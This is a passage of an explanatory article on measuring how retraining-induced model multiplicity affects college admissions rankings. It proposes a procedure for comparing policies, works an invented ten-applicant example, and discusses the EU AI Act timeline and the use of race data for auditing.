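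The researchers also tested how many models a developer needs. With artificial data for which they knew the right answer, 200 models trained on bootstrap samples came close to the result from 10,000. When they trained 10,000 models on the same data instead, they found far less of the conflict. On the COMPAS crime data, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48 percent of people, compared with 52 percent for an exhaustive set of more than two million models. In some tests, the researchers accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one, so part of the conflict may have come from weaker models.

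Under their proposal, the developer would give users a tool that shows the conflict ratio for each new person, and users would send cases with high ratios to human reviewers. As they acknowledge, this goes beyond what the Act requires of users. A university that trains its own model would be both developer and user.

The Act lists systems that determine admission to educational institutions among its high-risk uses. It exempts those that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. A model that predicts admission from personal data probably does profile people, which would rule out the exemption even if a university used the model only to set the order in which applications are read.

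The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has delayed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as admissions, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Because the Act covers the European market, it would not normally apply to an American college choosing students for an American campus.

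### A procedure for comparing two policies

A college could combine these ideas with the template from the admissions study as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the applicant pool, the size of the top pool, the merit proxies, the groups and the threshold for a reliable result.
2. Train models under both policies on the same bootstrap samples, and use every model to rank the same applicants.
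3. For each applicant, record p, the share of old-policy models that place the applicant in the top pool, and q, the share of new-policy models that do.
4. For each policy, report the average group shares, the merit proxies and the retraining noise, which is the average of 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q).
5. Report the policy shift, which is the average of (p − q)². By the earlier formula, this is how much more often an old and a new model disagree than retraining noise alone would explain.
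6. Count how many applicants in each group moved between reliably top, uncertain and reliably not top.

The threshold affects how many models the college needs. With 20 models, one differing decision lowers an applicant's self-consistency to 0.90, so only a unanimous result could meet a threshold of 0.95. The college needs at least 40 models for an applicant to meet that threshold when one decision differs from the rest. With 1,000 models, the standard error of p and q is at most 1.6 percentage points.

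### An invented example

In an invented example, ten applicants compete for four places in the top pool. Six applicants belong to group C and four to group D, and test percentile is the proxy for merit.

| Applicant | Test percentile | Chance under old policy (p) | Chance under new policy (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99 | 100% | 100% |
| C2 | 96 | 100% | 50% |
| C3 | 92 | 60% | 30% |
| C4 | 91 | 40% | 10% |
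| C5 | 88 | 0% | 10% |
| C6 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| D1 | 97 | 100% | 60% |
| D2 | 96 | 0% | 60% |
| D3 | 94 | 0% | 50% |
| D4 | 93 | 0% | 30% |

The college's report on the two policies would include these figures:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Group D's share of the top pool | 25% | 50% |
| Average test percentile of the top pool | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Reliably top | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain | 2 | 8 |
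| Reliably not top | 5 | 1 |
| Retraining noise | 9.6% | 31.6% |

A college that wants more applicants from group D would welcome the results in the first two rows, where the group's share doubles and merit hardly changes. The other rows count against the new policy, because it triples the number of applicants on whom two retrained models disagree and leaves only C1 with a reliable place.

An old and a new model would disagree about 33.6 percent of the applicants on average. Retraining noise accounts for 20.6 points of that, and the policy shift accounts for the other 13. The last table shows who moved.

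| Change of class | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably top under both policies | 1 | 0 |
| Reliably top to uncertain | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertain under both policies | 2 | 0 |
| Reliably not top to uncertain | 1 | 3 |
| Reliably not top under both policies | 1 | 0 |

Most of the newly uncertain applicants in group D are better off, because D2, D3 and D4 had no chance under the old policy and now have one. But D1, the group's strongest applicant, was certain of a place and no longer is. The rise in the group's share doesn't show this loss, and the overall count of uncertain applicants doesn't distinguish D1, whose chance fell, from D2, whose chance rose.

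The applicants' chances also show how much of the movement was within the groups. Adding up the absolute changes in their chances and halving the total gives 1.5 places. Group D gained one place from group C, so the other half a place moved within the groups, mostly from D1 to the rest of group D. This calculation cannot be done from the published admissions results.

After seeing both reports, the college might keep the new policy and try to make its ranking steadier. If it ranked applicants by their average result across the new models, C1, D1 and D2 would get places, and C2 and D3 would tie for the last one. Group D would have two or three of the four places.

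### What the college has to decide

The choice of merit proxy can determine which policy looks better. Using past admissions decisions as the proxy favours the policy that produced them, and test scores may understate what some applicants can do. Garg and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that skill has the same distribution in both groups, but no college can verify that from its applications. Reporting results for several proxies would at least show whether the comparison depends on which one is used.

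The choice of threshold matters less if the college reports results for more than one. With a self-consistency threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.95, C4 and C5 would count as reliably not top under the new policy, and the number of uncertain applicants would fall from eight to six. Graphing self-consistency at every threshold, as in the admissions study, prevents a college from reporting only the one that makes its policy look best.

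No calculation can settle how many reliable places an increase in a group's share is worth. García-Soriano and Bonchi treat the group target as a fixed requirement and then do the best they can for individuals. A college could instead set a limit on retraining noise first and then compare group shares. It could also plot the available policies and discard any that another policy beats on every measure. This shortens the list, but people who disagree about whether a higher minority share is a benefit will discard different policies.

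The comparison should include only policies the college could lawfully adopt. In the admissions study, the race-aware model produced both the higher URM share and the more consistent ranking, but colleges can no longer use it. They can still compare race-blind models that learn from different past decisions, leave out intended major or treat missing test scores differently.

The procedure also keeps the applicants fixed, although a new policy may change who applies. Garg and colleagues studied two colleges, where only the more popular one requires a test that costs money. Some applicants in the middle of the skill range skip the test and settle for the safer college, while some weaker ones take it because the popular college is their only chance of admission. As a result, the popular college can end up with the weaker class, which retraining a model on old applications would not predict.

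### Race data for auditing

A college can produce much of the report without information about race. It can calculate each applicant's chances of admission, the retraining noise and the policy shift, and can break down the results by family income or parents' education. It needs data on race only for the racial shares and the racial breakdown of who moved.

The Supreme Court's ruling restricts how colleges use race to choose students, not whether they record it. Federal officials have demanded admissions figures by race, which a college cannot supply without keeping the data. Lee, Harvey and colleagues wrote that some fair ranking methods would no longer be feasible, meaning those that need demographic data to produce a ranking. Their study used race to measure the results of a model that had no access to it.

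A college could do the same by storing race in a separate file. Staff who do not read applications would match it to the results after the models had run and publish only totals large enough to protect individuals. Applicants who decline to state their race would need their own row, because a change in how many decline could otherwise look like a change in a group's treatment.

Acting on the results carries more legal risk than holding the data. If a college adopts a policy because the report shows more Black applicants gaining places than losing them, an opponent could argue that it chose the policy for its racial effect, even though no model used race. The college could reduce that risk by choosing the policy on merit and consistency alone and checking the racial results afterwards, but the audit would then identify any loss of representation too late to help prevent it.
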